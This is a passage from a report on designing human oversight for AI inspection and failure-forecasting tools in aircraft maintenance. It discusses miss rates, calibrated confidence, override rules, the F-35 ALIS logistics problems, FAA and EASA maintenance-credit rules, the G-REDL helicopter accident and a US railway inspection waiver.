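The sample's results are also easy to misread. In the earlier example of 1,000 panels, the tool passed 941, and 940 of those were sound. A supplier could truthfully say that 99.9% of the panels the tool cleared had no defect, although the tool missed one defect in ten. Similarly, Imaging Technology News (2025) reports an AI system whose negative results on mammograms were right 99.8% of the time, although it detected only 74.4% of the cancers. When defects are rare, almost any tool will be right about most of the images it clears, so an auditor should ask what share of the defects the tool found.

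For an inspection where a miss could endanger the aircraft, the best default is for the inspector to read the inspection data before seeing the AI tool's result. A blind second reading is worth the extra work for a few parts, such as rotating engine disks. Planted defects and sampling can support either method, but neither planted defects nor sampling is a full check as EASA uses the term.

### When less human checking could be safer

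There is a serious argument for qualifying the tool and letting people check less. Inspectors miss damage too, and a missed crack led to the crash of Flight 232. If a tool misses 5% of defects and an inspector working alone misses 20%, the tool alone misses a quarter as many. Requiring a person to look at everything may also give false comfort, since a tired inspector clicking through 560 unmarked photographs adds little protection. It might be more honest to admit that the hangar relies on the tool and to pay for proper evidence of how well it works.

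Human checks can also make a good result worse. The aid in Bertović's experiment sized 94% of its indications correctly. After the trainees checked its work, only 86% were correct, because they had changed sizes that were right. She suspects that some misunderstood the measuring rule or made spreadsheet mistakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained staff. The result is still a reason not to assume that every extra human step adds safety.

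Machines already do some narrow measuring tasks very well. In Aust and Pons's study, a 3D scanner detected the damage on every defective blade, while people holding the blades scored 84%. The scanner took about 55 seconds per blade, compared with 22 for a person. But the test set had only 26 blades. Even if all of them had been damaged, a perfect score would show only that the detection rate was at least about 89%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also didn't test blades with built-up dirt, which might cause scanning errors.

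*Enhancing Aircraft Engine Part Inspection Using a Handheld 3D Scanner* (Aust and Donskoy, 2025) reports that a handheld scanner cut the measurement variation due to the equipment and its users from 39.9% to 8.5%, and needed 75% less labour. Both authors work for the engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney, so independent confirmation would help. The result is good evidence for letting a scanner measure damage, but weaker evidence for letting a learned model decide from a photograph that a part is undamaged.

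Checking less could also help inspectors work better. In the panel example, 1% of all panels were defective, compared with 15% of flagged panels. If people are more alert when there is more to find, an inspector who sees only flagged panels may judge them better, and could spend the time saved on places the drone can't photograph. This benefit is lost if the manager cuts the inspectors' hours instead.

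An organisation that wanted to stop viewing the unmarked images would have to show several things, in addition to having approved maintenance data that allow it:

- **The tool beats the inspectors it replaces.** Both should examine the same natural defects under working conditions, including at night. Anonymity matters here. Bertović cites a study in which experienced inspectors who feared being judged took hours over an area that normally took them far less time.
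- **No dangerous type of defect gets worse.** A better average could hide a kind of crack that people find and the tool doesn't.
- **The tool's miss rate is low enough for the consequences.** To show that it misses no more than 5% at 95% confidence, it would have to find 59 defects out of 59, and a critical part might need a much lower rate.
- **Its misses don't repeat.** This condition may be the hardest to meet.

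A tool that misses fewer cracks than an inspector on each inspection can still miss more over several inspections if it keeps missing the same ones. Suppose a crack can be inspected three times before it becomes dangerous. An inspector with an independent 20% chance of missing it each time has a 0.8% chance of missing it all three times. A tool that always misses the same 5% of cracks has a 5% chance. In practice, an inspector's misses are not fully independent and a tool's are not always the same, so the true gap should be smaller. But the software in Aust and Pons's study gave identical answers every time it was given the same images. That consistency, usually an advantage, means that checking the same images again would not catch a crack the software had missed.

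Reading first can supply some of this evidence with little extra work, because it records separate verdicts from the inspector and the tool on every photograph. Suppose that over a year the inspectors find 80 real defects, the tool finds 90, and 75 of these are the same. Together they have found 95. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is 80 × 90 ÷ 75 = 96, so about one defect escaped both. If they tend to miss the same faint dents, the real total will be higher. The organisation can't tell this from the verdicts, so it would have to inspect some of the aircraft again by a different method.

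## Designing displays, explanations, overrides and failure handling

Much of human oversight depends on what the screen shows, what the inspector can change, and what happens when the software fails. For example, if inspectors are to judge the images before seeing the tool's result, the software has to hide its marks until they have recorded a verdict. An organisation can write such details as requirements and test them before anyone uses the tool on an aircraft.

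### Which cockpit objectives suit a hangar

EASA's 2024 concept paper has ten objectives on explanations during use and 34 on other human factors, including teamwork with the system, spoken commands, user error and system failure. EASA considers existing interface guidance enough for Level 1A, adds principles for explanations at Level 1B, and sets new objectives for Levels 2A and 2B.

A maintenance organisation shouldn't follow that division too closely. The rudder tool is at Level 1B, so its supplier would have to explain the output but might not have to meet the objectives on failure, even though a silent failure could hide damage. The existing guidance is also of limited help because it is based on CS 25.1302, which covers the flight decks of large aeroplanes. EASA notes that air traffic management has no equivalent specification for equipment design, and names none for maintenance tools.

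Several of the Level 2 objectives suit a cockpit better than a hangar. One is to detect a user's poor decisions in time-critical situations, for example from stress in the voice. This would add little for an inspector, who can usually stop and take another image, and it would mean recording staff as they work. Another is for the system to propose alternatives and support its position. That could do harm if an inspector found damage the software had not marked and the software then displayed reasons for calling the area sound.

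EASA also wants these systems to adjust how they communicate according to the user's workload and fatigue. A tired inspector might then see a different display from the one the organisation tested, so a fixed display is the safer choice for inspection. The concept paper suggests voice output for physical maintenance work, where it could help a mechanic whose hands are full. But hangars are noisy, and users must be able to switch to another way of getting the information, not just mute the voice.

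The objective on shared understanding does apply here, in a simpler form. The inspector and the software must refer to the same part, seen from the same side. If the software mirrors an image, a mechanic could open up the undamaged side of the rudder and miss the wet cells. Hangar work also passes from one shift to the next, so the display should show the incoming inspector which areas a colleague has finished and which the tool didn't assess.

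*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a preprint since published in peer-reviewed form, groups its requirements into eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Developers can scale the requirements to the maturity of the design and the AI's autonomy. The preprint argues that sound principles of human oversight are unlikely to be enough without requirements this detailed. Its worked example is another cockpit, so a maintenance organisation would again have to select the requirements that apply to its own work.

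### What an explanation can do for an inspector

EASA calls an explanation relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. This is a useful standard because an explanation can be clear and accurate without helping anyone spot a mistake.

A highlighted area shows the inspector where to look, while a saliency map shades the parts of the image that most affected the model's output. If the shading falls on a reflection from the heater, the inspector has good reason to suspect a false alarm, but if it falls on the honeycomb core, they still don't know whether the pattern is water. EASA lists saliency maps among the possible methods but describes its list as illustrative because research is continuing.

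The shading also has to show which parts of the image affected the model's score. Testers can check this by covering the shaded area and running the image again. The score should change more than when they cover an unshaded area of the same size.

Similar past cases may be easier for an inspector to use. The tool could show earlier images of the same structure, along with what staff found when they opened it up. But if it retrieves only cases that match its own verdict, a wrong verdict will look well supported. It should show both the closest case with confirmed damage and the closest case confirmed to be sound.

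These measures help more with false alarms than with missed defects, because a missed defect leaves nothing on the screen to explain. For missed defects, the most useful display is a map showing what the tool assessed, what it didn't, and which defects it can't detect.

The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task rather than on how much the inspector trusts the tool. EASA suggests that a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation. That is reasonable for a busy pilot, but the inspectors who trust a tool most are probably the least likely to look for its mistakes.

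The evidence that explanations improve error detection is still weak. The July 2026 and Gommers mammography studies described earlier compared readers with and without AI support. Neither isolates the effect of explanations, which would require comparing the same AI verdicts with and without them.

A maintenance organisation could test for itself whether explanations help inspectors catch the AI tool's errors. Inspectors would judge a mixture of correct and incorrect results, half of them with explanations. The organisation would count separately the false marks inspectors rejected, the defects they found that the tool had missed, and the correct marks they wrongly rejected. If explanations raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, the organisation would need about 95 incorrect results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.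 It would need more if each inspector judged many images, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

### When a confidence figure misleads

EASA wants AI systems to be able to indicate confidence in their output, based on actual measurements or a quantified uncertainty. It says the explanation should include this figure "as needed", so a developer doesn't have to show it to every inspector.

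A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, 90% of the areas marked as damage with 90% confidence should turn out to be damaged. A figure calibrated in the laboratory can be badly wrong in a hangar, because damage is much rarer there.

Suppose half of the developers' test images show damage. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and because damaged and sound panels were equally common, all of that evidence comes from the image. In service, only 1% of panels are damaged, so the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99. The odds afterwards are:

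9 × 1/99 = 1/11

The chance of damage is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8%, although the screen shows 90%. An inspector who finds eleven false alarms for every real defect will soon ignore the number. Developers can correct the displayed figure if they know how common damage is in service, but that rate may differ between fleets.

A confidence figure that is accurate on average can also be too high for some types of area. Suppose the tool gives each of 1,000 areas a 98% chance of being sound and 20 are damaged, so the figure is correct overall. If 50 of the areas are old repairs and these include all 20 damaged areas, only 60% of the repairs are sound.

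These figures also describe single areas. If a rudder has 100 areas, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound, the whole rudder has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being sound.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, still described it as a draft in February 2026. They interpret it to mean that manufacturers will need to consider measures such as displaying the AI's confidence and requiring users to check its work when that confidence falls below a threshold.

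Such a rule can direct attention to doubtful cases, but it won't catch mistakes made with high confidence. In the repair example, all 20 damaged areas have a figure of 98%, so a 95% threshold would send none of them for checking. Most inspectors would learn more from a plain statement of trial results, such as "found 27 of 30 wet areas of this size in carbon-fibre rudders", than from a percentage on each image.

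### User error and tool failure

EASA expects AI to change the kinds of mistakes people make. Users may believe the system is doing a task that the procedure assigns to them. For instance, an inspector might assume that the rudder tool checks for impact damage, although it can detect only trapped water. Users will also have more output to acknowledge and approve, so slips such as pressing the wrong button will matter more.

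Training won't remove slips that the design encourages. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* recounts how Alphonse Chapanis showed during the Second World War that much "pilot error" came from cockpit design. Some aircraft had the landing gear control next to the bomb release, with tragic results. An inspection screen with "damage" and "no damage" buttons side by side encourages the same kind of slip, especially when someone is reviewing 600 photographs.

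The software should let an inspector correct an entry at any time before signing, and should keep the original in its log. It should ask for confirmation only when someone is about to remove a finding, because asking on every photograph would mostly teach people to confirm out of habit. It should not have a button that accepts all the remaining images.

EASA wants a system that goes wrong to distinguish between three conditions: it isn't working, it is working but producing inappropriate output, or it could work but its input is unreliable. For the rudder tool, these might be a crashed program, a model that has stopped marking wet cells, and a dirty lens. A crash is obvious, but a model that marks nothing is much harder to detect, which is why the test piece at the start of each shift is worthwhile.

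If the tool passes a check on the test piece at 10 p.m. and fails it at 2 a.m., every result in between is doubtful. The failure message should list those inspections so that someone can repeat them before the aircraft leave.

Partial failures can be just as misleading. Suppose a drone takes 600 photographs and 20 fail to upload. A screen showing "processing complete, 40 areas marked" would look normal. The software should compare the number of photographs taken with the number assessed, and prevent anyone from completing the record until the two match.

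EASA asks for failure messages that describe what went wrong, how it affects the output, what alternatives exist and when the system should be working again. It also suggests letting users switch off an AI function that is distracting them with wrong output. For this to work in a hangar, the camera, timer and plain images have to remain usable without the model. The inspection record should show that the AI was off, or a later reader may assume the AI had checked the rudder.

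### Overriding a maintenance system: the F-35

The American F-35 fighter shows what can happen when maintenance software is often wrong and people know it. Lockheed Martin's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) handled the aircraft's maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. Government Executive (2016) cites a 2014 television report on how hard it was for people to override ALIS, and notes that support teams had to use many workarounds.

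The problems persisted for years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) visited five F-35 locations for its March 2020 report, *F-35 Sustainment*. Users at all five said that electronic parts records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. In those cases, ALIS signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground, even though staff knew that the parts were correctly installed and safe.

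Users at one location reported zero to 400 record problems a week during six months of 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bloomberg News' *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says* reported that maintenance crews at one base estimated they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand. That is roughly the full-time work of three to six people. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that the military was grounding aircraft that the F-35 logistics system wrongly listed as unable to fly, according to Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions*.

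Squadron leaders sometimes flew the aircraft anyway, which GAO described as assuming operational risk. One commander said that in wartime his squadron would fly despite missing or incorrect data, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. GAO's findings on part records come from users' accounts and don't measure how often ALIS was wrong, but the complaint is hard to dismiss because GAO heard it at every site.

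ALIS is conventional software, and the problems GAO described came from bad records, but similar problems in an AI tool would probably affect its users in the same way. Suppose a system raises 400 grounding alerts, and 398 of them come from bad records. A leader who overrides all 400 will be right 99.5% of the time but will still send up two aircraft with real faults. A mechanic who has looked at the part and compared its number with the record therefore has a good reason to override an alert, but a leader who knows only that the system is usually wrong does not.

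The evidence needed to justify an override is harder to get with an AI inspection tool than with ALIS. A mechanic can see an installed part, but an inspector can't see water inside a rudder, so overriding a mark may require a different inspection method. Correcting a record should also clear the ALIS alert permanently, whereas rejecting a mark doesn't change a frozen model. The same mark may come back at the next inspection, and an inspector who knows that a colleague rejected it last time may reject it again without looking closely, even if water has got in since.

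The F-35 complaints mostly concerned false alarms, which irritate people and so get reported, unlike missed defects.

### Who may override, and under what pressure

A civil airline has no direct equivalent of the squadron leader who accepts the risk and flies. Certifying staff can't release an aircraft with a known non-compliance that endangers flight safety. A mark on a thermal image is only grounds for suspicion, so it probably isn't a known non-compliance by itself, but the organisation should treat it as an open item until someone resolves it with evidence.

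An inspector's right to override the tool should depend on whether they are adding a finding or rejecting one. Any qualified inspector should be able to add a finding immediately and without approval, because the worst likely result is unnecessary work. Rejecting one of the tool's findings could put a damaged aircraft back in service. The inspector's own judgement may be enough for a minor part, but the organisation should require a second method or a second inspector for critical structure.

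Any inspector should also be free to stop using the tool and switch to the fallback method. The engineering manager named in the list of decisions should decide whether to change the score threshold or turn off the image-quality monitor, because those changes also affect later inspections.

EASA wants recordings good enough to reconstruct the order of a system's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the user. For an override, the inspection record described earlier should also keep the image, the inspector's first verdict and the evidence for the final decision. The software can log most of this automatically, so the inspector should only have to add a short reason.

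Time pressure mostly pushes inspectors towards rejecting the tool's marks. If the tool marks a possible wet area at 5:15, the aircraft is due out at 6:00, and the fallback inspection takes two hours, the aircraft can leave on time only if the inspector rejects the mark. Rejecting it should require the same evidence as it would without time pressure, and the person responsible for the departure should have no say in the verdict. If that person asks the inspector to look again, the request should be recorded.

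Inspectors also need to know that an honest override won't be used against them. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* credits the US Aviation Safety Reporting System with steadily supplying information about what wasn't working in cockpits. The system gave pilots who reported their mistakes immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions. If managers use override records to rank or punish inspectors, staff will probably learn to agree with the software.

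### From principle to acceptance test

The table lists requirements for the rudder and drone inspections, based on these points. The numbers are illustrative, and an organisation should set its own before testing begins.

| Principle | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know when an image is unusable | The tool shows an image-quality warning before any verdict and withholds its marks | Night-shift inspectors receive 59 degraded images mixed with good ones. The tool warns about all 59, and inspectors retake each image or use the fallback method |
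| The inspector and the software refer to the same part | The inspector scans the part's label, and the screen shows location and orientation | Inspectors find every marked spot on a real rudder. The software rejects images that testers load from another rudder |
| Staff know what the tool hasn't covered | The screen separates "no mark" from "not assessed" and lists the defects the tool can detect | Inspectors list everything that still needs another method, with no omissions |
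| Explanations help people catch errors | Each mark comes with an explanation that the inspector can check against the image | Inspectors catch more wrong results with explanations than without, and reject no more correct ones |
| Confidence figures are accurate | Any figure shown matches actual results at the rate of damage found in service | Testers compare stated and actual rates, with separate results for repaired areas |
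| Inspectors can disagree with the tool | Adding a finding needs nobody's approval and takes no more steps than accepting a clean result | Inspectors catch as many planted errors under a simulated departure deadline as without one, within a margin set beforehand |
| Staff can correct mistakes | Inspectors can change entries until they sign, and the log keeps the originals | Inspectors correct planted wrong entries, and an auditor reconstructs every change from the log |
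| Failures are visible | The software can't produce a completed record while any image is missing | Testers remove 20 of 600 images, then cut the power during a second run. Both times the record stays incomplete |

The FDA's draft guidance takes a similar approach to testing people and software together. As Henry and Forton describe it, the maker of a tool that predicts sepsis should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and its confidence level. Testers should also check whether users recognise when to question or override the output. In some cases, the maker may need to compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it. The hangar equivalent is the earlier comparison of inspectors with and without the tool.

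The number of people in a trial matters as well as the number of images. If ten inspectors each see six degraded images and one ignores every warning, the group can still respond correctly 90% of the time. The organisation should report each inspector's result and look into any that stand out. The display may be at fault, for example if the warning colour is hard to see under the hangar lights.

The tests cover a particular display as well as a particular model. If an update makes the marks appear before the inspector records a verdict, the old results no longer apply, even if the model hasn't changed. The supplier should have to announce display changes in advance, and the organisation should repeat the tests they affect.

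## Letting forecasts change or replace scheduled inspections

Unlike an image tool, which affects how well an inspector examines a part, a failure forecast can affect whether anyone examines it at all. An airline can add a forecast's warnings to its scheduled work without changing the schedule, or it can seek maintenance credit, which is permission to use monitoring data to replace, delay or change a scheduled task. Credit needs much stronger evidence, because a defect that the forecast misses has more time to grow if the scheduled inspection is delayed or replaced.

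### What a missed defect costs

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 areas that staff inspect for corrosion every six years, and serious corrosion is developing in 20 of them. A forecast flags 18 of those 20. If the airline uses the forecast only to add early inspections, staff inspect the 18 areas early and find the other two at the normal inspection, as they would have without the tool. If the airline has credit to inspect unflagged areas every nine years, corrosion in the two areas missed by the same forecast can grow for another three years.

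Longer intervals also give inspectors fewer chances to find a defect. The inspector described earlier has an independent 20% chance of missing a crack at each inspection, and so a 0.8% chance of missing it at all three inspections before it becomes dangerous. If the airline replaces those three inspections with one, the chance of missing the crack rises to 20%.

A forecast has to make up that difference. If it misses 10% of these cracks, and its misses are independent of the inspector's, 2% of the cracks will be missed by both, compared with 0.8% under the old schedule. To match the old schedule, the forecast would have to catch 96% of them, even if staff found and repaired every crack it flagged.

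Adding warnings carries some risk, because inspectors who know the forecast rated an area low risk may look less carefully. The airline should therefore leave the rating off the work card.

Most airlines seem to use forecasts in this more cautious way. *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, a presentation in the German Aerospace Center's online library, quotes a 2023 white paper from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. The white paper described current health management as an additional monitoring activity for which regulators, operators and manufacturers still did not recognise certified credit.

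### EASA's corrosion case

Airlines now control corrosion with a fleet-wide programme. Staff first inspect an area at a set point in the aircraft's life and then at set intervals, which the airline periodically adjusts according to how severe the corrosion is. An aircraft parked by the sea can therefore have the same schedule as one kept mostly in a dry climate.

EASA's 2024 concept paper describes a model that would estimate a risk level for each area of each aircraft. The inputs would include where the aircraft had been, the temperature, rainfall and pollution there, its exposure to de-icing fluid, its repairs, its cargo (seafood, for example), and corrosion findings from the rest of the fleet. A planning engineer could use the risk levels to bring an inspection forward or postpone it.

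EASA places the tool at AI Level 1A if it only provides information, and at Level 1B if it supports the engineer's decision about when to inspect. It could reach Level 3A if it scheduled inspections without involving anyone at the airworthiness management organisation, though that would mean ignoring practical matters such as hangar space.

The AI level doesn't show whether the airline is taking credit. A Level 1A risk report can't change the schedule itself, but if a planner relies on it to move an inspection from year six to year nine, corrosion has the same three extra years to grow as if software had changed the date.

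The airworthiness management organisation would still be responsible for the schedule, and people would still carry out the inspections. But EASA does not set a maximum interval between inspections that would apply however low the predicted risk. This is a serious gap, because if a model consistently underestimates the risk in one area, that area's inspection could be postponed repeatedly.

EASA wants inspections done when airworthiness is not at risk, a finding is likely, and repair is still economical. These aims can conflict, since waiting makes a finding more likely but leaves less time before the damage becomes dangerous. However, inspecting less often may also improve safety, because mechanics can damage an aircraft when they open it up.

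Postponing inspections also removes some of the evidence about whether the forecast works. If staff rarely open the areas that the model rates as low risk, they will rarely discover its misses, and the model will have few examples to learn from. The airline should therefore keep inspecting a random sample of low-risk areas on the old schedule. If it opened 299 of them and found no serious corrosion, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such areas had any. That calculation holds only if the areas come from many different aircraft.

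### How regulators grant credit

The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), explains how US airlines can obtain maintenance credit. It is non-binding and has no separate provisions for machine learning.

Under the circular, an airline is taking credit when it relies on monitoring alone to judge whether a system is airworthy, or to adjust the interval or scope of maintenance. The monitoring system needs design approval for that use, and the airline needs authorisation to use it on a particular fleet. The airline must notify its FAA office at least 90 days in advance. Extra tasks with no effect on airworthiness don't need authorisation.

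The FAA does not allow monitoring to replace a "required inspection item", which is a check by an authorised inspector of work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Anyone who uses monitoring data to decide that an aircraft is airworthy needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, while someone who uses the data to change the maintenance programme must be trained but may not need a certificate. A mistake in such a change could affect a whole fleet, so an airline would be wise to have a certificated engineer review it.

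Manufacturers can also include monitoring when they develop the scheduled maintenance for an aircraft type. They use a method called MSG-3, in which working groups consider how each system can fail, what the consequences would be, and which task would prevent or reveal the failure. Issue paper 180, published in 2018, adds a level of analysis. According to Airbus' *Maintenance of tomorrow*, manufacturers can choose to use it to identify monitoring as an alternative to a conventional task. The International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) covers which parts of the monitoring system need approval from certification staff.

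Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* describes certification as a barrier to wider use of health monitoring, partly because the equipment is split between the aircraft and the ground. SAE International's *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) is meant to help by providing a checklist for the whole chain of equipment. The integrity it requires depends on how a failure could affect the aircraft.

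An application for credit involves four steps. Suppose, for example, that an airline wants to use sensors instead of a mechanic with a gauge to check tyre pressure, which the FAA mentions as something an airline might monitor.

The airline and manufacturer start with criticality, which is how serious a failure of the monitored system would be. A badly underinflated tyre, for example, can burst during take-off. The company that holds the design approval, usually the manufacturer, uses the criticality level to set minimum standards for data transmission, analysis and security. The FAA expects the computers on the ground to be as accurate and reliable as the rest of the monitoring chain, so a certified sensor is not enough if an office computer can corrupt its readings.

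They then need direct evidence that the monitoring detects the fault, meaning results from real faults or ones that testers introduced deliberately, not calculations or experience with similar equipment. The FAA's helicopter guidance calls for direct evidence for the more serious uses, and the agency's *Integrated Aircraft Health Monitoring* lists that guidance among its existing processes. Tyre-pressure monitoring is easy to test because a mechanic can let out a measured amount of air and compare the sensor's reading with a gauge. Corrosion inside a wing is much harder to reproduce, so most of the evidence has to come from areas that staff open up.

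The airline also needs a fallback. If a sensor stops sending data, a mechanic has to check the tyre by hand. The FAA wants airlines to identify lost data as early as possible, so the software must distinguish "pressure normal" from "no reading".

Finally, the airline introduces the system under controlled conditions, for example by keeping the manual checks for several months and comparing every result with the sensor data before relying on the sensors. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes a similar requirement for helicopter vibration monitoring in the UK. The manufacturer must complete a controlled service introduction before the Civil Aviation Authority approves a system. The approval covers how effectively the system detects faults, how its alert thresholds will change and how the manufacturer will support it.

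Airlines also need to learn from the system's mistakes after approval. The FAA expects them either to feed monitoring results into their existing maintenance surveillance or to tell the manufacturer and the agency about faults the system missed and alerts that a workshop could not confirm.

### What happened to G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was carrying 14 passengers and two crew from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen. Its main rotor gearbox failed and the rotor separated, killing everyone on board.

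Jarvis and Sleight, who investigated the accident for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, found that a fatigue crack had broken one of the gearbox's planet gears, which rotate around a central gear. The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system did not use machine learning. It compared vibration measurements with fixed thresholds and recorded when metal particles bridged the contacts of a magnetic detector. The industry treated the system as advisory, and mechanics still had to inspect the detector in that part of the gearbox every 25 flying hours.

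The vibration data gave no warning of the broken gear. Only 18 of the 98 vibration indicators for that part of the gearbox had alert thresholds, and none of those 18 were for bearings. A bearing's vibration is faint, fades with distance, and is especially hard to measure inside a set of moving gears.

On 24 March the system recorded 667 warnings from the metal-particle detector, but the engineers saw none because the data card hadn't closed down correctly. When that happened, the ground computer accepted the data but displayed no alerts. The helicopter had flown for more than ten hours that day, and the card held only about ten hours of data.

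The system recorded another 170 warnings on 25 March, and this time the engineers saw them. They found nothing when they first inspected the detectors, but later that day an engineer found a single particle, 2.88 mm long. The investigators never established why one particle would have caused so many warnings.

The engineers had some reason to think the particle was harmless. They had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the same job had left particles in other helicopters. Even so, they planned to replace the gearbox. They had also noticed an unusual vibration trend in another part of the gearbox, so they phoned the manufacturer for advice. That trend later turned out to be an error in the ground computer.

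The manufacturer's specialist believed the engineers had found particles in a different part of the gearbox. Neither side used the standard written report, which might have exposed the misunderstanding. The manufacturer emailed a list of checks and said the helicopter could fly the next morning if the engineers found nothing abnormal.

The engineers followed the email and identified the particle as silver or cadmium plating, which the manual described as unimportant. They cancelled the gearbox replacement. The particle had actually come from the gear that later broke. The manual had a separate procedure for particles found in that location, which required removing part of the gearbox and examining a ring of magnets inside. The engineers didn't carry it out because they assumed the email covered everything necessary.

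They did arrange extra checks of the detectors, but these found nothing over the next 31 flying hours. On the accident flight, the system recorded a new particle warning about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure. The crew didn't know about the warning because that detector had no cockpit display.

A more advanced model might not have helped. After the accident, GE Aviation reanalysed the vibration data using a computer model of normal behaviour built from fleet data. This method had outperformed fixed thresholds in trials, but it found no sign that G-REDL's planet gear was failing. A software error had made some of the bearing data invalid, so the result doesn't prove that there was nothing to detect. But in other cases of surface damage to these planet gears, up to August 2010, the manufacturer's HUMS data showed no change in vibration either. Staff had rejected all of those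 gears because of metal debris.

The maintenance programme assumed that a damaged planet gear would shed a lot of metal before it broke, but G-REDL's detectors caught only one particle before the accident flight. In 1986 the manufacturer had stopped supporting laboratory analysis of gearbox oil, arguing that waiting for conventional warnings never endangered an aircraft. Jarvis and Sleight thought oil analysis might have helped reveal the deterioration, and recommended that the manufacturer add it or another method.

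Their report made 17 recommendations, including a cockpit warning for the particle detector, better methods of monitoring planet gears, and closer examination of critical parts that workshops reject. It also recommended that operators receive detailed reports on the condition of parts removed after an alert. Forecasting tools need the same feedback, because an airline that sends away a suspect pump and never hears what the workshop found can't tell whether the forecast was right.

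G-REDL shows that an application for credit should list the failures that monitoring can't detect and keep a separate inspection for them. It isn't evidence that monitoring makes helicopters less safe, and Jarvis and Sleight regard monitoring as a significant safety improvement overall.

### Fewer visual inspections on US railways

US freight railways have asked for something close to maintenance credit for automated track inspection, which uses equipment on rail cars or locomotives to measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails. Automated inspection relies mainly on measurement and does not have to involve AI, but the disagreement is over whether it can justify fewer human inspections.

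In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked to reduce required visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, according to a decision letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025). The railways argued that automated inspection finds problems early enough for people to inspect less often. They said safety improved in extended tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even with visual inspections only twice a month, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, which supports the change, reports that automated inspection found more than ten times as many defects as visual inspection in some pilot programmes.

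These results are good evidence for using the technology, but weaker evidence for reducing visual inspections. The railways increased automated testing and reduced visual inspections at the same time, so the benefit of the extra testing could have hidden some harm from fewer visual inspections. A fairer trial would use the same amount of automated testing on two similar groups of track and reduce visual inspections on only one.

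A large total of detected defects can also obscure the kinds that only people find. Geometry equipment might detect 1,000 places where the rails are out of position when inspectors find 100, but still miss a blocked drain or a missing bolt. Cutting evenly spaced inspections from two a week to two a month would raise the average time between such a defect appearing and the next inspection from just under two days to more than seven.

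In a 2025 letter, US senators supported the technology but opposed loosening inspection and repair requirements in exchange for it. They noted that the previous administration had proposed requiring automated inspection. Under the senators' approach, automated inspection would be an added layer of protection.

The track workers' union, which objects to the reduction in inspections, also said the decision would eliminate jobs, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*. The union and the railways both have a financial interest in the outcome, which makes an independent trial more valuable.

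On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration approved a five-year waiver that allows less frequent visual inspection, though it granted less than the railways had requested. Railway Age counted at least 12 conditions on the waiver. The agency's Railroad Safety Board said the waiver would let railways demonstrate how well expanded geometry testing works alongside "a uniform level of reduced visual inspection". The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) also presents the waiver as a way to collect data.

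Leffler reports in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that the railway CSX planned to start using the waiver on parts of its network on 1 July 2026. Some politicians want to prevent such reductions in visual inspections. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would legally require at least two visual inspections a week on main-line track designated for Class 3 speeds or higher.

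A temporary waiver is a reasonable compromise because the reduced schedule ends unless the agency renews it. But five years is a long time to wait if the results are poor, so the agency should decide in advance which results would end the trial early.

### When to lengthen an interval, and who can restore it

An airline should consider a longer interval only if the defect gives a measurable warning early enough for staff to act. If data reach the planners once a week, an engineer needs three days to review an alert, and the airline needs two weeks to arrange an inspection, the forecast has to give at least 24 days' warning. On G-REDL, the only particle anyone found appeared 36 flying hours before the accident.

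The airline also needs direct evidence of how often the forecast misses defects. In the earlier crack example, the forecast had to catch 96% of cracks to match the old schedule. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch 74 out of 74 cracks. Most airlines will have fewer real examples of a dangerous defect than that, so they may have to pool data with other airlines or accept a smaller extension.

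The new interval should have a fixed maximum, and the airline should approach it in small steps. It could extend the interval from six years to seven, then compare the findings with those from aircraft still on the old schedule before considering eight. While it is extending the interval, it should not remove another inspection that covers the same defect.

Lengthening an inspection interval should normally need approval from the aviation authority, but restoring the original should be quick. The FAA already accepts that airlines may act earlier than the manufacturer's alert level requires. Its example is an airline that replaces a brake with 5% of its wear remaining instead of waiting until 2%. The table suggests who should be able to restore the original interval for corrosion inspections.

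| What happens | What returns to the original interval | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft's data stop for longer than the approved gap | Every extended inspection on that aircraft | Software automatically, or the planner on duty |
| The aircraft's use moves outside the forecast's operating limits | The affected inspections on that aircraft | Planner on duty |
| An inspector finds serious corrosion in an area rated low risk | The same area on similar aircraft | Airworthiness management organisation |
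| The manufacturer discovers a new type of failure | The affected area on every aircraft of that type | Aviation authority, on the manufacturer's advice |

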